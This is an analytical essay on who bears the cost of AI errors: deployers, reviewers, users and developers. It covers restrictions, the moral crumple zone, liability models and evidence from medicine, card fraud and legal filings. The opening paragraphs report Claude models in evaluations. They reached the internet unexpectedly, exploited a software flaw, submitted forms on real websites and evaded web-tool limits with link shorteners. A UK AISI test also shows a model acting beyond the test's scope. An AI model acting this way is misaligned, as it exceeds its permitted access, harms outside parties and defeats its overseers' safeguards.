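Anthropic restricted its own models in several steps during 2026, in tests where it was both developer and deployer. On 23 July it began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations, which test whether a model can break into computer systems. It stopped all of these evaluations that day after finding signs that Claude may have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later safeguard, a program that watches for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

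On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or fee. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web tool, which shows that a partial restriction may not hold. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

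Anthropic described the real-world impact of the October cases as minimal, so direct loss doesn't explain these restrictions well. In July, the company stopped the tests a week before it told the public, so public blame can't have caused that decision. Caution is a better explanation, although Anthropic may have foreseen the criticism. The October decision is more ambiguous because it followed months of publicity about similar incidents, and Anthropic had briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites. An outsider can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

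The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, made a similar change after testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time and no longer is. The institute has no sales to lose, so it presumably acted out of caution or concern about public criticism.

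### What restriction costs

Restrictions take staff and time. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April and cut off most outbound internet traffic. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some releases or paused some training, which can leave customers waiting for better models. Tests without the live web may also reveal less about how a model will behave once it has access.

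A deployer can also set its limits too low. In the refund example, raising the agent's limit from $100 to $200 saves $40,000 and causes $30,000 of harm, so it is worth doing. An airline that fully compensated passengers and also lost more than $100 in future profit for each wrongly cancelled trip would still keep the limit at $100.

Some restrictions pass the risk of errors to users. Suppose an agent that rebooks flights picks the wrong date 1% of the time, customers who rebook on the website themselves do so 2% of the time, and each mistake costs $300. The airline is liable for the agent's mistakes but not for the customers'. If it replaces the agent with a link to the website, it saves $3 per booking in expected damages, but customers now bear $6 in expected losses and have to do the work.

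Designers have a similar incentive when a product can run either autonomously or under human control. *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, by Langlais and colleagues, studies robots of this kind, where the designer faces product liability in the autonomous mode. If the user pays for accidents under human control, the designer can save money by handing the hardest situations to the user, even when the robot would handle them better.

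A third company may impose the restriction, as when a website blocks a customer's personal agent. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) argues that neither the website nor the user should have complete control. A website that can block agents at will protects its systems, but it discourages users and agent providers from investing in automation that it could later block or charge for. If users can always use an agent, agent providers have too little reason to invest in safety, because other people bear some of the harm.

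Zhang and Xu propose a compromise that guarantees access only to agents that meet certain conditions. For example, the user must have authorised the agent and be able to revoke that permission, and the agent must keep records that others can audit. Their simulations suggest that this wastes less than either extreme, though they chose the numbers for illustration. Somebody would have to pay to check the agents, and a small provider might find certification too expensive. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would have failed the authorisation condition, since nobody had authorised it to delete anything.

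## When human review prevents errors and when it only absorbs blame

The refund example assumed that clerks handle every large request without making mistakes, but real clerks do make them, especially if they only approve what an agent has drafted. A reviewer can stop an error if she has time to look for it, information that would reveal it, and the authority to hold the reply back. If she lacks any of these, she adds little except someone to blame, though the deployer may still benefit from having her there.

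### How review time affects the number of errors caught

Suppose an airline's AI agent drafts 480 refund replies a day, 20 of them are wrong, and each wrong reply causes $100 of harm. The clerks who review the drafts cost $30 an hour and work eight-hour shifts. A clerk can read a draft and spot an obvious blunder in one minute. With two minutes, she can also open the passenger's booking, and with four she can compare everything with the fare rules.

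| Time per reply | Clerks needed | Daily wages | Errors caught, out of 20 | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | $240 | 2 | $200 |
| 2 minutes | 2 | $480 | 8 | $800 |
| 4 minutes | 4 | $960 | 16 | $1,600 |
| 6 minutes | 6 | $1,440 | 18 | $1,800 |

A four-minute review is best because it prevents $640 more in harm than it costs. A one-minute review costs more than it saves. An airline that bears less than 60% of the losses wouldn't pay for review of any length just to prevent errors.

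More time doesn't help a clerk who sees only the agent's summary of the booking, since the summary may contain the same mistake as the reply. A clerk who needs a manager's permission to block a reply, or whose bonus depends on how many she approves, will probably let doubtful ones through.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is named for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term compares them to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that they protect the system's reputation.

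One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about a recurring clog in the pipes but had kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming it "primarily on human error".

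Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. They had the authority to override the safety system but lacked the information to see that they shouldn't. The safety driver in the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a different problem, because her job was to take over in an emergency, which required constant attention to a car that seldom needed it. She faced possible criminal charges when Elish wrote. These cases show that the nearest human can be blamed, but not how often this happens, because Elish chose them to illustrate it.

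### When a deployer gains from a reviewer who catches nothing

An airline usually can't escape damages by blaming a clerk, because she is its employee. Blaming her might still help it keep customers who would forgive one careless employee more readily than a faulty system. Under a negligence standard, a court might also take the clerk's presence as a sign of reasonable care. The deployer can gain more if the reviewer is a self-employed professional with her own liability insurance, because victims can then collect from her.

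In the earlier example, an agent caused $1,000,000 of harm a year, and a deployer that bore all of it bought an automated check, scope restriction and human review. Suppose the deployer could instead pay $60,000 a year for a reviewer who catches no errors but bears part of the loss.

| Measures | Cost of measures | Remaining harm | Deployer's total | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check, scope restriction and effective review | $380,000 | $100,000 | $480,000 | $480,000 |
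| Check, scope restriction and a reviewer who bears 40% of the loss | $260,000 | $300,000 | $440,000 | $560,000 |
| Check and a reviewer who bears 60% of the loss | $110,000 | $600,000 | $350,000 | $710,000 |

The deployer gains by replacing effective review once the reviewer bears more than about 27% of the loss. If the reviewer bears more than half, the deployer also drops scope restriction.

But a reviewer who expected to pay $360,000 a year in damages, as in the last row, would demand at least that much in extra fees, and the deployer would save nothing. The arrangement therefore saves the deployer money only if the reviewer underestimates their exposure, the reviewer can't afford to turn the job down, or the law excuses the deployer without making the reviewer pay. In the last case, the victims bear the loss.

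### Human-AI lending teams

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested how readily people hold the human responsible. Across four studies, 1,801 online participants read about a two-member team that processes loan applications. An internal investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, but participants didn't learn which member had caused it. Some read that the team was a human and an AI system, and others that it was two humans. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a 100-point scale.

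| Study | Participants | Mistake | Whose responsibility | Score with an AI teammate | Score with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified financial information | An employee's | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| | | Wrong file numbers | An employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients couldn't repay | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
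| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| | | | An employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The human received 7 to 14 more points when the teammate was an AI. (The 65.6 may be a misprint for 64.6, which also appears in the paper and fits its other results better, in which case the largest difference would be 13 points.) People even took more responsibility themselves, although they had no reason to think the mistake was theirs.

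Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy, or how free each teammate seems to be to choose its actions. In the second study, participants rated the human's autonomy at about 71 out of 100 relative to an AI teammate and 53 relative to another human. Statistically, this difference accounts for 5.3 of the 12.2 extra points of responsibility, so more than half of the effect has some other cause. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answer. Two other explanations did worse, since the effect didn't depend on how much of a mind people saw in the AI or on whether the AI made them feel less valuable at work.

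The autonomy explanation fits the earlier bank-hacking experiments, in which people blamed the AI more than its user when the AI itself had chosen to hack. People may therefore blame a deployer's staff less when its agent acts alone. Nyilasy and colleagues also suggest that the effect could reverse if an AI had broad authority.

The studies are limited because participants only imagined a mistake at a lender, so nobody lost a job or had to pay a customer. All the stories were about loans, and the researchers didn't register their plans in advance. Blame moved from the AI to the human, which resembles blame leakage. But the blame scale left out the lender, the vendor and the developer, and participants might have blamed the lender just as much in either case. The shift is still a warning to employees who work with AI. Nyilasy and colleagues advise employers to spell out who may override the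 system and to log what it recommended.

### Models of human attention

Economists have modelled how liability affects both the reviewer's effort and the AI's quality. In Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, a developer sells predictions to a user, such as a doctor. The AI predicts, for example, whether a patient has cancer. The user can then spend mental effort on judging whether a risky treatment would be worthwhile for this patient. If she doesn't, she simply acts on a favourable prediction. She makes the effort only if its cost, k, satisfies

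k ≤ (1 − φ̃)(1 − v)(αh − vw)

Here φ̃ is how accurate she believes the AI is, v is the chance that the risky option pays off, w is her gain if it does, h is the harm to someone else if the prediction is wrong, and α is the share of that harm she bears. Suppose the risky option pays off half the time and gains her 100 when it does, a wrong prediction causes a harm of 200, and the AI is right 80% of the time.

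| User's loss share | Most effort she will make if she knows the AI is 80% accurate | Most effort if she thinks it is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 25% or less | 0 | 0 |

The user's overconfidence in the AI halves the effort she is willing to make. It can also make the AI worse. If she always believes the AI's accuracy is halfway between its true value and 100%, an improvement from 80% to 82% looks to her like one from 90% to 91%. If she is liable, she will then pay only half of what the improvement is worth in avoided damages, so the developer invests too little.

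Obidzinski and Oytana would make the user bear the whole loss if she judges the AI's accuracy correctly. If she overestimates it, they would have her bear just enough of the loss that she still makes the effort to think, and the developer would bear the rest. For example, if thinking costs 3 and she believes the AI is 90% accurate, she must bear at least 55% of the loss. If the developer bore all of it, she would never make the effort, so that rule is right only when her effort isn't worth its cost.

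They find that a negligence rule can do better still. Under this rule, the developer pays for all the harm if the AI falls below a required quality, and the user pays for all of it otherwise. But a court would have to know what quality to require, which is difficult with new technology. If it set the standard too high, the developer might prefer to miss it and pay damages, and the user, owing nothing, would stop thinking. The court also couldn't judge how hard the user had thought.

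*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) examines systems that act alone until they meet a situation they can't handle, such as partly self-driving cars. The less often the user has to step in, the less attention she pays, and the more harm she does when she has to act. In the paper's example, the effort of each intervention also counts as a loss of 40 to her.

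| AI's autonomy | How often the user steps in | Harm per intervention | Average harm | Total cost, including development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 12 | 41 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 6 | 39 |

The low-autonomy system does more harm than having no AI because the user steps in less often and much less attentively. It is still worth having because it saves effort.

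If the developer is liable and sells to everyone, it loses 1 per user on the low-autonomy system and earns 1 on the better one, so it builds the better one. But a quarter of users don't realise that their attention slips, and they will pay less for a system that would prevent their mistakes. The developer can earn 2 by raising the price and selling the better system only to the other three-quarters, but on the same figures it would earn 5.5 by selling them the low-autonomy system. The average total cost would then be 44.5, compared with 41 if everyone had the low-autonomy system, so making the developer liable could raise the total cost.

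In an extension, users know their limits and can choose how attentive to be. They pay more attention when they bear more of the loss, but this effect weakens as the AI becomes more autonomous, because they have to step in less often. A fully liable user who steps in for one case in ten has only a tenth as much to gain from staying alert as one who handles every case.

### How often professionals catch the AI's mistakes

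Some of the best evidence on human reviewers comes from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

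The radiologists could see the same images as the supposed AI, so they had the information they needed. Presumably most would have rated more of those images correctly without the suggestion. The experiment doesn't show how often reviewers miss errors in hospitals, where an AI product should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. But reviewers who rarely see a mistake may become less watchful.

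Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no AI. The review also finds that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check, and that the AI's explanations don't reliably help, since some made people trust wrong advice more.

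In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and the improvement was much smaller when the suggestions were biased. The staff who gain most from an AI's help may be poorly placed to notice when it is wrong. A deployer that introduces AI so it can hire cheaper, less experienced staff shouldn't count on them to catch its errors.

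### How jurors judge professionals who disagree with AI

A reviewer's own legal risk can also discourage her from overruling the system. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed.

| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
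|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleeding too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | nearly 75% |

Jurors judged the same mistake by a radiologist much more harshly when an AI had got the case right, and more leniently when they knew that the AI also makes mistakes. A deployer that measures and publishes its system's error rates could therefore make it less risky for staff to disagree with the system.

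The same team then varied how the radiologist worked, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In this 2026 study, 282 people read that the radiologist saw no bleeding on a scan the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when he had also read it beforehand.

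The extra reading protected the radiologist but didn't help the patient in the story, since he missed the bleeding both times. In practice, radiologists who form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer might defer to it less and catch more errors. The researchers expect this, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, but their experiment didn't test it. A hospital that introduced double reading because of these results would gain legal protection, and possibly accuracy, but would use more of its radiologists' time. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI had missed the problem too.

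Suppose an AI flags a scan that a radiologist considers clear, and there is a 2% chance she is wrong. If every missed bleed led to a trial and jurors decided as in the first experiment, overruling the AI would give her a 1.5% chance of losing a lawsuit. Ordering another test carries almost no legal risk, even if the patient doesn't need it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests. This is a medical example of De Chiara and colleagues' result that liability can cause wasteful checking.

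Judgments about treatment are less one-sided. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on appointed medical experts instead of juries. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

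| Who judged | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI's advice | Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as "60.07".) The AI's support raised Americans' ratings by 0.42 for either dose. German physicians rated the nonstandard dose 0.76 higher if the AI had recommended it, while the AI's support made almost no difference to the German public's rating of that dose.

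Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law needn't stop doctors from using AI. That is reassuring for a hospital that wants doctors to follow good advice, but less reassuring if it relies on them to reject bad advice. Americans still gave a score of 5.03, well above the middle of the scale, to a doctor who chose the standard dose against the AI's advice, so the pressure to agree with the AI isn't overwhelming. The results come from a single cancer case, and the researchers didn't ask whether the hospital should pay for having adopted the AI.

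### When a named person improves care

Many employers would argue that people take more care over decisions they have to answer for. If nobody is named as responsible, each employee may assume that someone else checked. Nyilasy and colleagues accept that greater human responsibility can prevent such gaps. In Obidzinski and Oytana's extended model, users pay more attention when they bear more of the loss.

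But holding reviewers responsible can only increase the effort they control. In the airline example, a clerk with one minute per reply misses 14 errors that she would catch with four minutes. Blaming her for those errors doesn't give her more time, and she might respond by blocking every reply that looks unusual, including correct ones, or by finding another job. If the airline bears the cost of those errors, it has a reason to hire more clerks. The clerk should therefore be responsible only for errors that a careful person could have caught with the same time and information, and the airline should be responsible for the rest.

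The reviewer also needs to be as safe from blame when she overrules the agent as when she approves its work. If her manager investigates every refund she wrongly blocks but accepts "the system said so" as an excuse for those she wrongly approves, putting her name on the decision will make her defer to the agent more. The radiology experiments suggest that courts could create the same imbalance.

Even a conscientious reviewer may stop looking if she almost never finds anything. A deployer can test for this by secretly adding known errors to her queue and removing any she approves before they reach a customer. If she catches 16 out of 20, her approval is some evidence that an output is correct, but if she catches only two, the deployer needs to give her more time or better information, or fix the system. A deployer that keeps a reviewer mainly to take the blame would rather not run this test,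 because it would produce a record of how little the review achieves.

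## Do firms that bear the loss spend more on reliability?

In the basic accident model, a deployer that bears more of the loss spends more on preventing errors. To test this on real companies, researchers would need a change in who pays for errors, a comparison group unaffected by that change, and a measure of spending or errors before and after.

Suppose one state makes airlines pay for their AI agents' mistakes, and each airline there raises its yearly spending on safeguards from $200,000 to $300,000. In a neighbouring state with no new law, each airline's spending rises from $200,000 to $260,000 over the same period. The law probably explains only $40,000 of the increase, because something else, such as growing use of agents, raised spending by $60,000 in both states. Researchers would also want to count errors, since an airline could spend the $40,000 on paperwork that proves its diligence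 but doesn't prevent mistakes.

No published study of AI deployers seems to meet all these conditions. The closest is an experiment that asked managers what they would do. Card fraud, payment scams and medical implants offer better data on what companies did after a change in who paid for losses, though these cases are less similar to AI.

### What managers planned

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, tested how American managers react to information about the law. Their working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), gives the effect sizes. In August 2019 they surveyed 1,245 managers at healthcare, transport and retail businesses with at least 50 employees. A control group of 241 read a general paragraph that mentioned safety, bias and privacy but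 no law. Each of the other managers read about one of four kinds of law.

The group most relevant to the question of blame, 254 managers, read a reminder that existing tort law may require companies to avoid negligent uses of AI that could harm the public, and that a company could already be liable for hiring and firing decisions it makes with AI. All participants then said how many business processes they would use AI for in the coming year and divided an AI budget among six purposes.

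| Difference from control group | Reminder of existing liability | Proposed general AI law | Industry regulator | Data-privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes that would use AI (average 3.4) | −0.62* | −0.55* | −0.39 | −0.44* |
| Budget share for AI strategy (average 14.6%) | +2.7 | +3.0* | +2.2 | +0.4 |
| Budget share for training staff (average 16.4%) | −2.0 | −2.3 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| Budget share for buying AI software (average 15.0%) | −2.0 | −1.7 | −1.9 | −1.1 |

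(The budget rows are in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.)

The reminder of liability cut planned use of AI by 18% of the average, the largest drop of the four. It also raised managers' ratings of the importance of safety by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The fall in planned use fits the earlier prediction that a deployer uses AI less when it expects to pay for more of the harm. But the part of the reminder about harm to the public described negligence, under which a careful company owes nothing. Lee and colleagues think the managers were unsure how existing law applies to AI.

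The evidence on spending is weaker. On an AI budget of $100,000, the reminder moved about $2,700 into strategy and took about $2,000 each from training and software, but none of these changes is significant at the 5% level. Of the 24 differences across four kinds of law and six budget purposes, six are significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. The reminder had no detectable effect on the total AI budget.

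None of the six purposes was reliability. "Strategy" meant developing an AI strategy that fits the company's business strategy, which could include a testing plan or just a series of meetings, and Cuéllar and colleagues count ethical issues as part of it. Less training could even make a deployer's AI less reliable in practice, because untrained staff may catch fewer errors. The reminder also led managers to plan to hire more managers, but not detectably more technical workers.

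The drop in planned use came mainly from businesses with revenue under $10 million. Larger ones, when reminded of liability, planned to give strategy a larger share of the budget and to hire more managers. If companies acted on these plans, the same liability could lead a small airline to drop its agent and a large one to appoint someone to oversee it.

The researchers' summary for Brookings, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, notes that the findings concern intent, not actual behaviour. The managers spent about seven minutes on the survey, three years before ChatGPT, and none of them was deciding what an AI agent may do with a customer's money. The law in the reminder also applied to the control group, so the experiment measures the effect of thinking about liability rather than bearing more of it.

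### What deployers actually spend

Deployers' financial accounts would be better evidence, but no public figures for 2025 or 2026 appear to show how much of their spending on testing, monitoring and human support is due to liability. Total spending alone wouldn't show why a company spent the money. An airline that keeps 50 people behind its chatbot may fear lawsuits, or may know that many passengers prefer to talk to a person. Companies' own explanations are also ambiguous. In the survey mentioned earlier, the business leaders who slowed their use of AI for fear of errors may have worried more about losing customers than about paying damages.

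The generative AI exclusions that American insurers began adding in January 2026 could provide a better test, because policies renew at different times of the year. A deployer whose policy renewed in January may have lost its cover nine months before a rival whose policy renewed in October. If researchers could see both companies' reliability budgets for those nine months, they could compare them much as in the example of the two states. The comparison would fail if insurers had excluded the riskiest deployers first.

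Researchers could also compare deployers that count as manufacturers under Europe's new product liability directive with deployers that don't. Some companies might take their own name off a vendor's agent to avoid liability, which would be a response worth measuring too.

### Card fraud after October 2015

For years, criminals in the United States could copy the magnetic stripe of a payment card and use the copy in shops. The bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. Since October 2015, the shop has been liable if the copied card has a chip and the shop has no terminal that reads chips, as Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) explain in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*. The bank recovers the money through a chargeback, which reverses the payment to the shop.

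This works like a negligence rule with one clearly defined precaution. Suppose a terminal costs a shop $500 a year and stops $1,500 of counterfeit fraud. The terminal saved the shop nothing before the change but $1,500 afterwards, so buying one then made sense.

According to Visa (2019), the number of American locations accepting chip cards grew from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019. The Federal Reserve (2018) reported that fraud with counterfeit cards fell from $3 billion in 2015 to $2.6 billion in 2016. In Visa's figures, counterfeit fraud in March 2019 was 62% lower than in September 2015 across all shops, and 87% lower at shops that had completed the upgrade to chip cards.

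The new rule probably explains much of the rush to buy terminals, but banks were also issuing chip cards at the time, and the number of Visa chip cards grew from 159 million to 521 million. The United States had also lagged behind many other rich countries in adopting chips, as King (2019) notes in *Future of US Fraud in Post EMV Environment*, so some shops would presumably have switched without the rule. Fuel pumps had a later deadline and could serve as a comparison group, though they are harder to upgrade than shop terminals.

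Visa's two percentages also suggest that some criminals moved to shops that hadn't upgraded. If the upgraded shops had $80 of every $100 of counterfeit fraud at the start, an 87% fall would have left them with about $10. Total fraud fell by 62%, to $38, so fraud at the other shops must have risen from $20 to about $28. In that case, a shop's new terminal would have reduced its own fraud by more than it reduced fraud overall.

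Other criminals moved online, where chip terminals don't prevent fraud. Gerdes and Greene (2018) found that remote card fraud rose between 2015 and 2016 while counterfeit fraud in shops fell, leaving the overall rate by value stable. The number of fraudulent card payments grew from 63.5 million to 71.4 million. But fraud was already rising steeply before the change. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) puts the number of fraudulent payments by credit card at 14.0 million for 2012 and 30.4 million for 2015. So without the new terminals, the overall rate might have kept rising.

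Banks' own losses are a misleading measure of success. Security Magazine's *Debit Fraud Loss Rates Decline After Chip Cards Introduced* reported that banks' loss rate on debit cards fell by about 28% in 2016. But banks' share of all debit-card fraud losses fell from 58% in 2015 to 42%, according to Rippleshot's *Fed Report Shares Data On Issuer Debit Card Fraud Losses*. If total losses had stayed the same, the smaller share alone would have cut banks' losses by 28%. The two figures may not cover the same period, but at least part of the fall in banks' losses probably came from shops bearing more of the fraud.

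A similar rule for AI would make an airline liable for its agent's wrong answers unless it had installed a particular automated check. The card figures suggest that most airlines would install it. They are weaker evidence that errors the check doesn't cover would also fall.

### Payment scams in Britain

Since 7 October 2024, a British rule has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. Many large banks already repaid some victims under a voluntary code, but the receiving bank usually paid little. The receiving bank's share of losses therefore rose most, and it is the bank best placed to notice an account that criminals use to collect money.

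The trade body UK Finance counted losses of about £460 million from such scams in 2023 and £451 million in 2024. The number of cases fell by a fifth, from about 232,000 to 186,000. The rule applied only for the last 12 weeks of 2024, so it can't directly explain most of that fall, although banks knew it was coming and may have prepared. In the first half of 2025, losses were 12% higher than a year earlier, but the number of cases fell again.

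Fewer but larger losses could mean that banks got better at stopping small frauds and that criminals turned to investment scams, which bring in more per victim. Some customers may also have become less careful because they expected a refund, though banks can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent. The rule took effect across the whole country on the same day, so there are no unaffected British banks to use as a comparison. The clearest effect so far is on compensation. Banks returned nearly nine-tenths of the eligible money to victims in the first months, but this figure doesn't measure what they spent on prevention.

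### When suppliers of medical implants became targets

The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo had a better comparison group. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by a small American company, Vitek, began to fail in many patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent millions of dollars defending itself. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped or restricted sales of materials to makers of permanent implants.

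Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, whose suppliers faced no such surge in lawsuits. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. Patenting by the material suppliers didn't change significantly. In 1998 Congress passed a law shielding suppliers from most of these claims.

Another explanation is that patients and investors lost interest in implants, especially as silicone breast implants faced mass lawsuits at about the same time. The comparison with other devices doesn't rule this out on its own, because that scare was also specific to implants. Patents also don't measure safety. Some of the missing inventions might have been safer implants, and others might have failed as Vitek's did.

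DuPont's position resembles that of an AI developer whose model a small medical start-up has built into a product. If the start-up can't pay, the developer may face the lawsuits. It could then make the model more reliable or refuse medical customers. DuPont had little to gain from improving its Teflon, since that wouldn't have fixed a badly designed jaw joint, and the company earned almost nothing from each implant. A developer has more control over its model's accuracy but, like DuPont, may give up a small market that brings large lawsuits.

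### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Lawyers' use of AI offers evidence about AI errors themselves. Courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it, whatever tool helped write it. In June 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A law firm that uses such a tool is the deployer, and the lawyer is the user. Lawyers were responsible for their filings long before ChatGPT, though, so the number and size of the penalties have changed but who pays them has not.

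Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that it listed 712 decisions in late December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Most cases involve people representing themselves. In October, Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company, counted 1,492 American cases, 587 of which involved a lawyer.

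The number of cases with invented citations more than tripled in eleven months, but lawyers were also using AI more, so the increase doesn't show that penalties failed. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey of law students working at firms over the summer, in which the share using AI on the job rose from 80% to 96% in a year. If AI-assisted filings doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 and cases with invented citations rose from 400 to 600, the error rate would fall from 0.4% to 0.3% even though the count rose by half. Nobody can calculate the actual rate because the number of AI-assisted filings is unknown.

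The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had 117 for the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. The latest figures will probably grow, since he keeps finding older decisions. Judging by the quarterly numbers, 944 of his cases date from before 2026, over 200 more than his database held at the end of 2025. In Britain, the number of new cases may be rising. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), by the barrister Lee, listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases on 3 September, and his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) followed on 28 October.

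A fall wouldn't prove that penalties work, either. Courts were getting tougher by June, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), but Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. The companies that make those tools don't pay the lawyers' fines. They may have improved their products because lawyers who risk fines prefer tools that invent fewer cases, in which case blaming users affected developers through the market. Or the models may have invented fewer cases because they improved generally.

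Some errors have also become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February ruling in which a federal appeals court said the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of the law. A judge can check in seconds whether a case exists, but has to read it to learn whether it supports the lawyer's point. A drop in recorded errors could therefore mean that lawyers are making fewer errors or that fewer are being caught.

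Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves might help show whether penalties reduce errors. In Charlotin's entries from spring 2026, judges often fined lawyers or ordered them to take courses, but mostly warned people without lawyers. If errors per filing fell faster among lawyers, that would be some evidence that penalties work. But lawyers also have better tools and more training, and they know what a real citation should look like.

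### How large the lawyers' penalties are

Most American lawyers in Vaquill's database paid nothing to the court or the other side. Of its 587 entries, 158 (27%) record a payment of more than $1, with a median of $3,000. The largest payment was $110,204, though these totals can include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Professional sanctions appear in 116 entries. A New York judge who had already ended a case over false citations ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The Canadian record in June 2026 was C$31,150, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

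A typical fine adds little to a lawyer's reasons for checking citations, as a hypothetical brief shows. Suppose reading every cited case takes an hour and costs $300. If 5% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case and courts notice half of those, a lawyer who doesn't check has a 2.5% chance of being caught. If a lawyer who is caught has a 27% chance of paying a $3,000 fine, the expected fine is about $20. To justify the hour of checking, being caught would have to cost the lawyer $12,000 in total. A suspension or the loss of a major client could easily cost that much, so the reputational penalty probably matters more than the fine.

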